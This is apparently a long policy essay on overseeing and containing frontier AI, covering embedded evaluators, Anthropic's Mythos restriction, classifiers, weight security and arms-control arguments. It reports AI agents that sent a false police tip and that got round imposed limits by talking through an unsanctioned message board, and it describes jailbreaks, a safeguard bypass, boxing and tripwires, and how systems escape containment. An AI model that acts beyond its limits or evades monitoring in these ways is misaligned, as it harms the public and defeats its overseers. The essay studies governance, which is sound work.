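On paper this covers access and competence fairly well. The power to intervene stays within the company, because the outside auditor reports to the board committee and the accord gives no public body the right to see the report or act on it. A determined board could do a lot, since it can dismiss the chief executive. But directors also have to consider the company's commercial position, and safety and revenue conflict when they are deciding whether to stop a profitable model.

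The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. A signatory that dropped its outside auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

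### Who appoints the evaluator

Dave Karpf objects to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Bank supervisors are inside banks because the government requires it, he writes, and such monitoring doesn't work without that force and the threat of heavy fines. He argues that pay makes the problem worse. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. If the company's backers match the salary, the evaluator depends on them instead. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

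Karpf goes too far in attributing to Amodei a belief that the industry can regulate itself. The September essay already asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. A second essay, on 30 November, said that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put the public at risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out what Amodei now wants in law. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, and government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, whereas the power Amodei described in June covered only releases. Congress has passed no such law, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton quotes, expects the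 Trump administration to veto anything that passes.

Voluntary steps also have some merit in the meantime. Amodei argues that good practice spreads through competition, because recruits tell the companies they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. OpenAI's response in September fits this account, but the version that spread offered less access, which shows the weakness of relying on competition.

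Karpf compares the embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. The comparison supports a somewhat different lesson from Karpf's. American law already required listed companies like Enron to have an outside audit. The problem was that Enron chose and paid its auditor, and also bought lucrative consulting services from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A law that only required AI companies to hire evaluators could therefore create the same conflict of interest. Licensing the evaluators would help, as would having a public agency appoint them and pay them from an industry levy.

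Even then, people would move between the overseers and the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained in September 2026 that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public agency that funds AI research. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

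In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October. The tip had been marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm.

Anthropic had the power to stop this, since it owned the model and could cut off the model's internet access at any time. Recognising that a language model shouldn't be sending tips about murders took no special expertise. The weak point was that nobody responsible for the model knew what it had done. Even a company with every record on its own servers won't find out in time unless a person or a monitoring program looks at the right one.

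Embedded evaluators probably wouldn't have found the tip themselves. Six people can't read everything a company's models do, and they would be unlikely to start with a small model. They might, however, have noticed that the company's monitoring didn't cover this kind of activity, since an outsider with enough access can ask about procedures. A reporting law would have helped less. California's 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents and starts when the developer discovers one, so it puts no pressure on a company to look harder. After the Hugging Face attack, Onwurah had asked the British government what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

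Better oversight could have shortened the two months to perhaps an hour, but the police would still have received the tip. Oversight without containment can find a fault, stop it from recurring, give legislators evidence they would otherwise lack, and deter a company from cutting corners. But it can't undo an action a model has already taken or retrieve weights someone has already copied.

In October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported the Philadelphia tip along with other unintended actions on real websites and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This suspension contains a running system, and if it had been in place and working in July, the tip could not have reached the police. But somebody has to check that the connection is closed. OpenAI had set limits on the agents that attacked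 Hugging Face, and according to Onwurah's letter they got round them by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Without monitoring, nobody can tell whether a boundary is holding or has failed. Similarly, a government that can't inspect developers doesn't know whether they have obeyed a ban on training a dangerous model or hidden the work.

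## Containment: technical and institutional limits

Anthropic contained a running system when it cut its internal evaluations off from the internet. Six months earlier, it had withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public to keep a capability from spreading, which arms-control specialists call nonproliferation. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, uses "containment" much more broadly to mean society keeping control of a technology.

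Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, describes containment as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". His book *The Coming Wave*, in a passage reprinted by Rowe (2025) in *FROM THE PAGE*, defines it as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". Stopping a technology from spreading is only one example. Suleyman warns against picturing containment as a "magic box" and prefers the image of guardrails. On this view, regulation is part of containment, though he thinks it is not enough by itself.

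Aviation is an example of containment in Suleyman's sense, but not in the nonproliferation sense. He told Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, that today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft show how strict licensing can contain a technology. Authorities do decide which aircraft may fly and can ground them, but almost every country has aircraft. Anyone who concludes from aviation that licensing could keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading is confusing the two senses.

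The claim that AI can be regulated but not contained also depends on what "containment" means. If it means what Suleyman means, every effective rule contains AI a little, and there is little contrast between regulation and containment. If it means strong nonproliferation, the claim may well be true, but a government might still be able to withdraw a product or delay a capability by a year.

Suleyman's definition is also hard to apply in practice. A system's escape or a theft of weights happens at a particular time, but people could argue for years about whether society has lost control of AI. In *AI's Wave*, a review of Suleyman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find many of the book's ten steps toward containment naive and doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development worldwide. From here on, containment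 means a limit on a particular system or on who holds a capability.

### Isolation, access and theft

Developers usually contain a running system in an isolated test environment, a computer or network from which it can't reach anything else. They decide what the system may read, which programs it may run and what may leave the environment. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of containment methods. "Boxing" restricts what a system can sense and affect, "stunting" gives it inferior hardware or data, and "tripwires" shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

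All of these measures make a system less useful. A sealed system can't do any work, and even a system that only answers questions can influence the person who reads the answers. An agent that repairs software needs access to the software, and often to other machines, and each connection is another thing to secure. Test environments have also failed in practice, as in the July attack on Hugging Face that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts.

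Restricting access limits what customers can get from a model that runs on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests and answers for dangerous uses such as hacking. If a classifier flags one, the service blocks the request and passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach the worst material.

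Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. A "universal" jailbreak is more serious because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. As of 30 June, nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

Safeguards of this kind do little if somebody steals the model's weights. Developers can encrypt the weights, let very few people copy them and limit how fast data leaves the building. The speed limit works because the files are so large. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, sending them all over a connection capped at one megabyte a second would take about 32 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out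 on a disk.

### What no program can decide

The title *Superintelligence cannot be contained* suggests that efforts at containment are hopeless. The paper, published in a journal in 2021, rests on a mathematical proof short enough to follow in full.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program T will finish or run forever when given an input I. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no checker can answer this correctly for every program and input, though a checker can work for a great many programs.

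Now suppose somebody had a harm checker, Harm(R, D), which always determines correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation, where the run can't hurt anyone.
2. If that run finishes, do something that harms people.

The program HaltHarm harms people if and only if program T finishes on input I. A harm checker run on HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T finishes, which would solve the halting problem. Since solving the halting problem is impossible, no harm checker can exist.

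Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No algorithm can carry out this strategy, because none can determine in every case whether the machine will cause harm.

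The proof is valid, but it applies only to a checker that must be right about every possible program. It doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is harmless. Engineers already prove that restricted kinds of software behave correctly, for instance in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but think it won't help, because a machine restricted enough for such proofs would be useless for problems like epidemics or climate change.

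Their definition also requires that a containable machine be free to act whenever it is harmless, which goes beyond safety. A cautious operator can give up that requirement and use a guard that allows only the actions it has shown to be safe. Such a guard would refuse a lot of harmless work, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Fable 5's classifiers follow a similar policy, though they rely on statistical evidence instead of proof.

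Some limits work without predicting what a program will do. An operator can stop a program after an hour without knowing whether it would ever have finished. A machine with no connection to a power grid can't switch the grid off, whatever it computes. The proof also depends on isolation, since HaltHarm's first step, running T, is harmless only because T can't affect the outside world.

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result, to suggest that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox finds that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether a machine is, for example, intelligent, moral or contained, so deciding these things is not necessarily impossible.

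The halting argument counts against any law that requires one universal test to certify every AI system as harmless. Regulators will have to work with evidence about particular systems, as they do for other software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are right to feel confident, but they doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence. They may be right, since a system much cleverer than its designers might find a way out that the designers missed. Whether it could is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle, and the theorem has even less to do with whether governments can stop other developers from building such a system.

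### Selected users, licensed sites and state custody

Institutions can limit who holds a capability even when they can't make the model safe. The mildest way is to choose who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access" program, in which organisations that defend important software get a capability first.

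Deciding how many users to admit is difficult. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations in April and announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Each new user helps the defence but also adds people who might misuse their access or let others in. Within weeks of the April announcement, a group of outsiders had reached the restricted model through one of Anthropic's vendors, though Fortune (2026) reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks.

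A government could go further and license the places where developers may train or run such models. Inspectors would then know which sites to visit, and running a model anywhere else would be an offence in itself. The government could also control an input that every developer needs, most obviously advanced chips. Suleyman suggested to Axios that the thinking behind export controls on China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

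Under state custody, the government holds the model's weights and decides who may use the model, or forbids private possession altogether. This removes the commercial pressure to release it. But it also gives the capability to an agency that may want to use it for spying or war, and the secrecy around such work makes outside oversight harder. Custody works best against private misuse and worst against a rival state, which can still train its own model.

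### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans for a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and similar abilities would soon reach developers who might be less careful. The company offered selected partners up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws in their own software first.

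Outside tests broadly supported the claim that this model was unusual. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, mostly on tests of writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The uncertainty range is wide, from three to thirteen months.

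The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws is weaker. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that it is better at this than other models. Epoch AI is less definite. Among 21 notable organisations, serious recorded flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but the partners were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

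#### What the delay was used for

The partners spent the first weeks mostly finding flaws, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Patching was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

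The Cloud Security Alliance found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities disclosed by that date, or about 6%. Anthropic had already pointed out that most of the 90-day repair period remained, and that its count probably missed some repairs made without a public advisory. But it also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. By late May, then, the delay had led to many more flaws being found than repaired, at least in open-source code.

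Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards, and doubled the staff working on them in the month before it released Fable 5. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic may have finished the work between those dates, but a company that judges its own safeguards has a commercial reason to approve them early.

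Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in response to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling the model. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone, including the defenders. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that weaker models already on the market, one of them Chinese, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new classifier. If Anthropic's account is right, the order interrupted the defensive work for over two weeks without containing the capability that prompted it.

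#### How soon others caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that spring, roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI found it clearly weaker at writing exploits than the version the partners received. OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access for vetted users. If it had sold the same abilities to any customer, Anthropic's restraint would have achieved much less.

In July, the UK and US governments' testing institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

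Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. It did this even though Moonshot, according to Maier, had tried to reduce its ability to write working exploits before publishing it.

So a model of this class was free to download about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after it released Mythos 5. This fits the usual gap. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure, based on a different model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic had expected many competitors to catch up within six to twelve months.

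The restriction was therefore weak containment, and Anthropic didn't control how long it would last. It could have gained at most seven months over an unrestricted release in April, and only if Fable 5's safeguards held. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The companies were already withholding a more capable model by the time the public could download one with June's capability.

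#### The attacks and disclosures that followed

Attackers were using AI agents within months of Fable 5's release. Booz Allen cites reports that, by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. It thinks AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions, and that this greatly increases the speed, scale, precision and persistence of sophisticated attacks.

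The August attacks are weak evidence that the Mythos restriction failed, because they came more than two months before anyone could download a model of that class. Such attacks also don't prove that the restriction was useless, since nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April.

The surge in newly reported flaws is even harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But he also thinks the strain on security teams looks like "the system working", because more people were repairing software. Defenders can learn from a disclosure what to fix, and attackers can learn where to look. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was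 already public. The months gained through a restriction are therefore most useful to organisations that install repairs quickly.

To learn whether the restriction reduced the damage from attacks, investigators would need to know which models attackers used and whether those attackers exploited flaws that the partners had found but not yet repaired.

### One model, three responses

Suppose a company trains a model that can break into the control systems of most water utilities. A law requires developers to test for such abilities and install safeguards before release. The company runs the tests, finds the problem and delays its launch by two months. The public version refuses to help with attacks, but the law does not cover the original version, which the company's researchers are already using.

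An overseer inside the company discovers that no one is monitoring this internal use. The company's managers promise to fix it, and a public agency can order them to if they don't. The agency then restricts the full model to one licensed site and allows only utilities and their suppliers to use it, so that they can find and repair flaws in their systems.

Seven months later a developer abroad publishes an equally capable model. The law still binds the first company and the overseer is still based there, but neither can do anything about the new model. The limit no longer keeps the capability from anyone. A utility that used the seven months to repair its systems is much safer than one that didn't.

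| Response | What it changes | Who must cooperate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule: test the model and add safeguards before release | How the company behaves, and what the public version will do | The company, and a regulator able to judge the tests | The tests miss the ability, or the developer is beyond the law's reach |
| An overseer: outside evaluators inside the company | What outsiders know about the model, and how soon | The company's staff, and an agency willing to act on the findings | The evaluators look in the wrong place, or nobody acts on what they find |
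| A limit: one licensed site and selected users | Who can use the full model, and for how long others must wait | The company, every approved user, and any other developer able to build an equal | Somebody steals the weights, a user lets others in, or another developer publishes an equal |

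## The argument that AI can be regulated but not contained

In the example of the water utilities, the limit stopped working when a developer abroad published an equally capable model. People who think AI can be regulated but not contained expect most limits to end that way. Writers make the case differently, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copying an AI capability is cheap, so containing it requires compliance from almost everyone able to develop or hold it.
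2. States and companies gain by breaking a limit that others keep.
3. Outsiders can't easily detect who is breaking it.
4. AI benefits so many people that no government can keep up restraint for long.
5. Therefore governments can shape how people develop and use AI, but they can't contain it.

### Three versions of the argument

Koonin's paper comes closest to this form. He names three obstacles to controlling AI development: verification, self-interest and the benefits of the technology. On verification, he compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes large plants and rare materials that inspectors can look for. A biological weapon may take only a good laboratory, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that training an AI model leaves no such trace. AI also makes biological weapons harder to control, since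 it can help design sequences that screening doesn't detect.

On self-interest, Koonin points to climate agreements, which have fallen far short of their goals. He argues that countries keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that limits on AI would reduce their military as well as economic power. He also expects the limits to constrain open societies more than authoritarian ones, because outsiders can check whether an open society complies but would have to trust an authoritarian government's claims. AI's benefits also make restraint harder to accept. Giving up nuclear weapons had little effect on daily life in most countries, but restricting AI could slow progress in cancer diagnosis and drug development.

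Koonin still wants governments to act, but with the aim of "shaping AI development rather than preventing it". He recommends stronger defences, public money for research into how models work, and continued American leadership in frontier AI. He also supports international bans on narrow uses, such as AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, because the harm is severe and little is lost by banning them.

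Suleyman shares much of this diagnosis but refuses to give up on containment, by which he broadly means society keeping control. He writes that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", but insists that it must be. He considers regulation essential but insufficient, because it doesn't stop accidents or determined criminals, replace the money companies would lose, or remove countries' strategic reasons to build. He therefore asks which features make a technology easier to contain. AI lacks most of them, since it is general-purpose, consists largely of software and offers a military advantage. However, advanced chips depend on scarce machines and knowledge, which makes AI easier to contain, at least for now.

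In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread gradually through organisations and stay under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They reject nonproliferation as infeasible and brittle. If a country's safety depends on keeping a model from malicious users, one theft or one cheaper training method can end that safety. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would also leave many products dependent on the same models, with the same flaws.

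They prefer measures that build resilience, such as early warning systems, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, and tighter control of the materials a bioterrorist would need. They acknowledge that some of this advice depends on their view of AI. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, keeping it among a few closely watched developers would be appealing and possibly necessary, and promoting open models could be dangerous. They recommend open models cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

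### How many developers have to comply

Koonin describes AI development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, and thinks a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about five companies in the race, or a dozen at most. Both can be right, because many organisations can train a smaller model but few can train one that beats the best existing models. Koonin's example of a model that anyone could train on rented computers has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

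A limit on developing the next, more capable model therefore needs only a few developers to comply. The first premise is much stronger for capabilities that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations share their code, data and methods, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. The number of developers who have to comply therefore grows from the day a capability first appears.

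Slowing the leaders may also slow the companies that copy from them. Ferguson quotes Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies use distillation to "illicitly extract the innovations of American companies". If this is accurate, those companies' progress depends partly on stronger American models, and a leader that paused would stop supplying better ones.

This effect would come late, however. The followers could keep copying the leaders' existing models, so they would slow down only once they had nearly caught up and the leaders had lost most of their advantage. A follower with good researchers and enough chips could also keep advancing without anyone to copy. Because followers depend on leaders, a pause would probably slow global progress somewhat, but it wouldn't keep the leaders safely ahead.

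### Whether defecting pays

The second premise treats AI development as an arms race, in which each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a simple game to show how this changes if AI could cause a catastrophe. Two players each decide whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there may be a catastrophe in which each player loses ten units. The table gives the expected result for one player at three levels of risk.

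| This player | The rival | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With no risk of catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does. If catastrophe is certain, holding back is always better, and no agreement is necessary. At a 50% risk, each player does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, the arms race becomes this kind of matching game once the risk passes 45%, and building never makes sense above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. Human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget, so the real thresholds could be much lower.

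In a more elaborate model, Grace finds that a player can do best by putting everything into safety even when the rival puts everything into speed. In that example the risk of doom is only 7%, but half of the safety work also makes the rival's system safer.

Restraint could also fail easily in this game. It is in both players' interest only if both see the danger, and they may disagree about the risk. Suppose one government puts the risk at 10% and another at 50%. The first builds whatever the second does, and the second then does better by building too.

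Ferguson's case for restraint rests more on the danger the United States and China pose to each other. China is behind in AI and has reason to fear that the United States will use its lead for a devastating cyberattack. China might respond by taking control of Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. The United States already spends more on interest than on defence, and Ferguson thinks it can't afford an uncontrolled arms race. He wants AI arms control between the two countries, and he wants them to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to keep Mythos-class models from everyone else.

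Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take the opposite view. They observe that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for a similar reason, fearing that China would gain an advantage.

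Ferguson's own precedent also counts against his argument, because the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson argues that China should talk now because it is behind and vulnerable, but a government in that position may prefer to catch up first.

His plan to keep powerful models from third parties is easier to reconcile with both governments' self-interest, since neither loses much when a criminal group can't get one. But the plan has already failed for the first models it was meant to cover, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of that class, is free to download. An agreement would now have to cover some later, more dangerous capability, and China would have to stop its own companies from publishing models that have it.

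### What a defector could hide

Koonin argues that a data centre for training AI differs from one for advertising or weather forecasting "only in degree, not in kind". A large enough difference in degree can still help an inspector, because the data centre for a frontier training run is so large that it is hard to hide, even if outsiders can't tell what it is computing. A small run is easy to hide but generally produces a weaker model.

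The third premise is therefore strongest when applied to older capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. A country might reliably detect an attempt to build the world's most capable model but be unable to detect attempts to reproduce one from two years earlier.

How much a country wants to hide also depends on why it is building advanced AI. In an arms race, a government that has promised restraint gains by cheating in secret. In Grace's matching game, it wants to hold back if its rival does, so it has a reason to admit inspectors in exchange for the same access to its rival's facilities. Inspection would still have to be good enough to reassure both sides.

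### Public support for restraint

Koonin expects oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers to oppose lasting limits on AI development. He accepts that many Americans are hostile to AI, but argues that they overwhelmingly object to its use in fields such as hiring and policing, and to its demand for energy. He does not think they object to the United States staying at the frontier.

The polls suggest he underestimates the opposition to rapid development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 Americans in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half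 said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63%, in February.

Fox News polled voters even more directly on Koonin's trade-off. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

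But respondents to the AP-NORC poll could agree that AI is developing too fast without having to accept a later cancer drug or a smaller pension fund in return for a slower pace. It is also unclear whom a worried voter should support, since 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Koonin's explanation of why climate policy failed also fits AI imperfectly. He argues that cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on particular groups, while the benefits are vague and distant. A limit on the next generation of models would leave oncologists with the tools they already have, and the future benefits they would forgo are also vague and distant. The immediate losers would be AI companies and their investors, who are well organised. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund supported by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million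 in a year to oppose AI rules. Restraint may well prove politically unsustainable, but more because of industry pressure than because patients and farmers demand better models.

People can also slow AI development without objecting to it. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data centre projects worth a total of $156 billion, according to a count Ferguson cites. Koonin treats worries about AI's energy needs as resistance to its use, but companies need data centres to train models as well as run them.

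### Acting before the effects are known

Public support for a limit often grows only after people have seen the harm, which brings back the Collingridge dilemma that Amodei raised. Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that by the time the need for change is apparent, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". A town can easily plan its streets for buses before everyone owns a car, but nobody knows then what the traffic will be like.

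Lawmaking is slow as well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes this "pacing problem" as structural, meaning that legal institutions are unable to keep up with technological change. Together the two problems support the argument against containment, because lawmakers who act early have to guess what to limit, and if they wait, they have to restrict something millions of people already use.

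Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He proposed relying less on forecasts and keeping technologies easy to change after people have adopted them. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his work on it.

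Applied to AI, his advice favours hosted models over open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also start from the premise that AI's effects are hard to predict, but they see open models as a source of resilience. The disagreement is partly about which mistake would be worse. Releasing a dangerous model can't be undone, but leaving a few companies in control of AI could also become very hard to reverse.

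Unlike the technologies that fit the dilemma best, AI arrives as a series of models. Before a company releases a new one, no hospital or bank depends on it, and regulators have already seen what the previous one did. A government that acts too late on one model gets another chance with the next. This only partly resolves the dilemma, because investors have usually paid for the next model's data centres long before anyone tests it.

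### Whether more capable AI is inevitable

Collingridge thought technology becomes difficult to control. Technological determinists make the stronger claim that technologies develop in an order set largely by their own logic and that societies have to adapt to them. On this view, somebody will build more capable AI whatever governments decide. Koonin's claim that capable AI is coming "regardless of what any single jurisdiction does" is weaker, because it leaves open what several jurisdictions could do together.

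Grace argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than most people assume. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, for example, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. Neglect can also delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

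The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, collects dozens of cases in which countries or companies delayed or abandoned a technology, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas thinks such cases are easy to overlook because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that exist. People also often assume that a weapon a state turned down would never have worked.

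The economist Matt Clancy sets out both sides of a related dispute about how much the path of technology depends on chance. On one side, inventors may explore only a few of a vast number of possible technologies, and those that get an early lead tend to keep it. On the other, the useful technologies may be few enough that inventors would find them by many different routes. If language models are among those few, one country's refusal to develop them would change who built them and when, but perhaps not whether anyone did.

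Grace and Maas refute the idea that societies always build whatever they can. Their cases are weaker evidence on whether every country would abstain from something as valuable as AI. Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but several built them, and strong containment would have required all of them to abstain. Maas also concedes that AI lacks some features that helped past restraint, such as a long development period with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI companies still earn money from each new model, and several compete at the frontier. Public aversion, though, has grown since he wrote in 2022.

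Believing that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who doubt that technology drives history but warn that "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences". In the matching game, a government that is certain its rival will build AI does best to build it too, which gives the rival the same reason to build.

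### What follows if the premises are true

If all four premises hold, strong containment will almost certainly fail. It fails if even one developer exceeds the limit, and under the second and third premises, many developers have a reason to do so and a good chance of escaping notice. Suppose ten developers could build a forbidden model and each has a 10% chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is about 35% for one year and about 0.5% for five years.

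Weak containment does much better with the same numbers. On average, nine of the ten developers still comply at the end of the first year, so fewer people have the capability and others may have to wait for it. The first premise, that containment needs near-universal compliance, is false for a limit meant to delay. Grace describes the underlying mistake as the assumption that "if stalling AI can’t be forever, then it’s essentially zero time".

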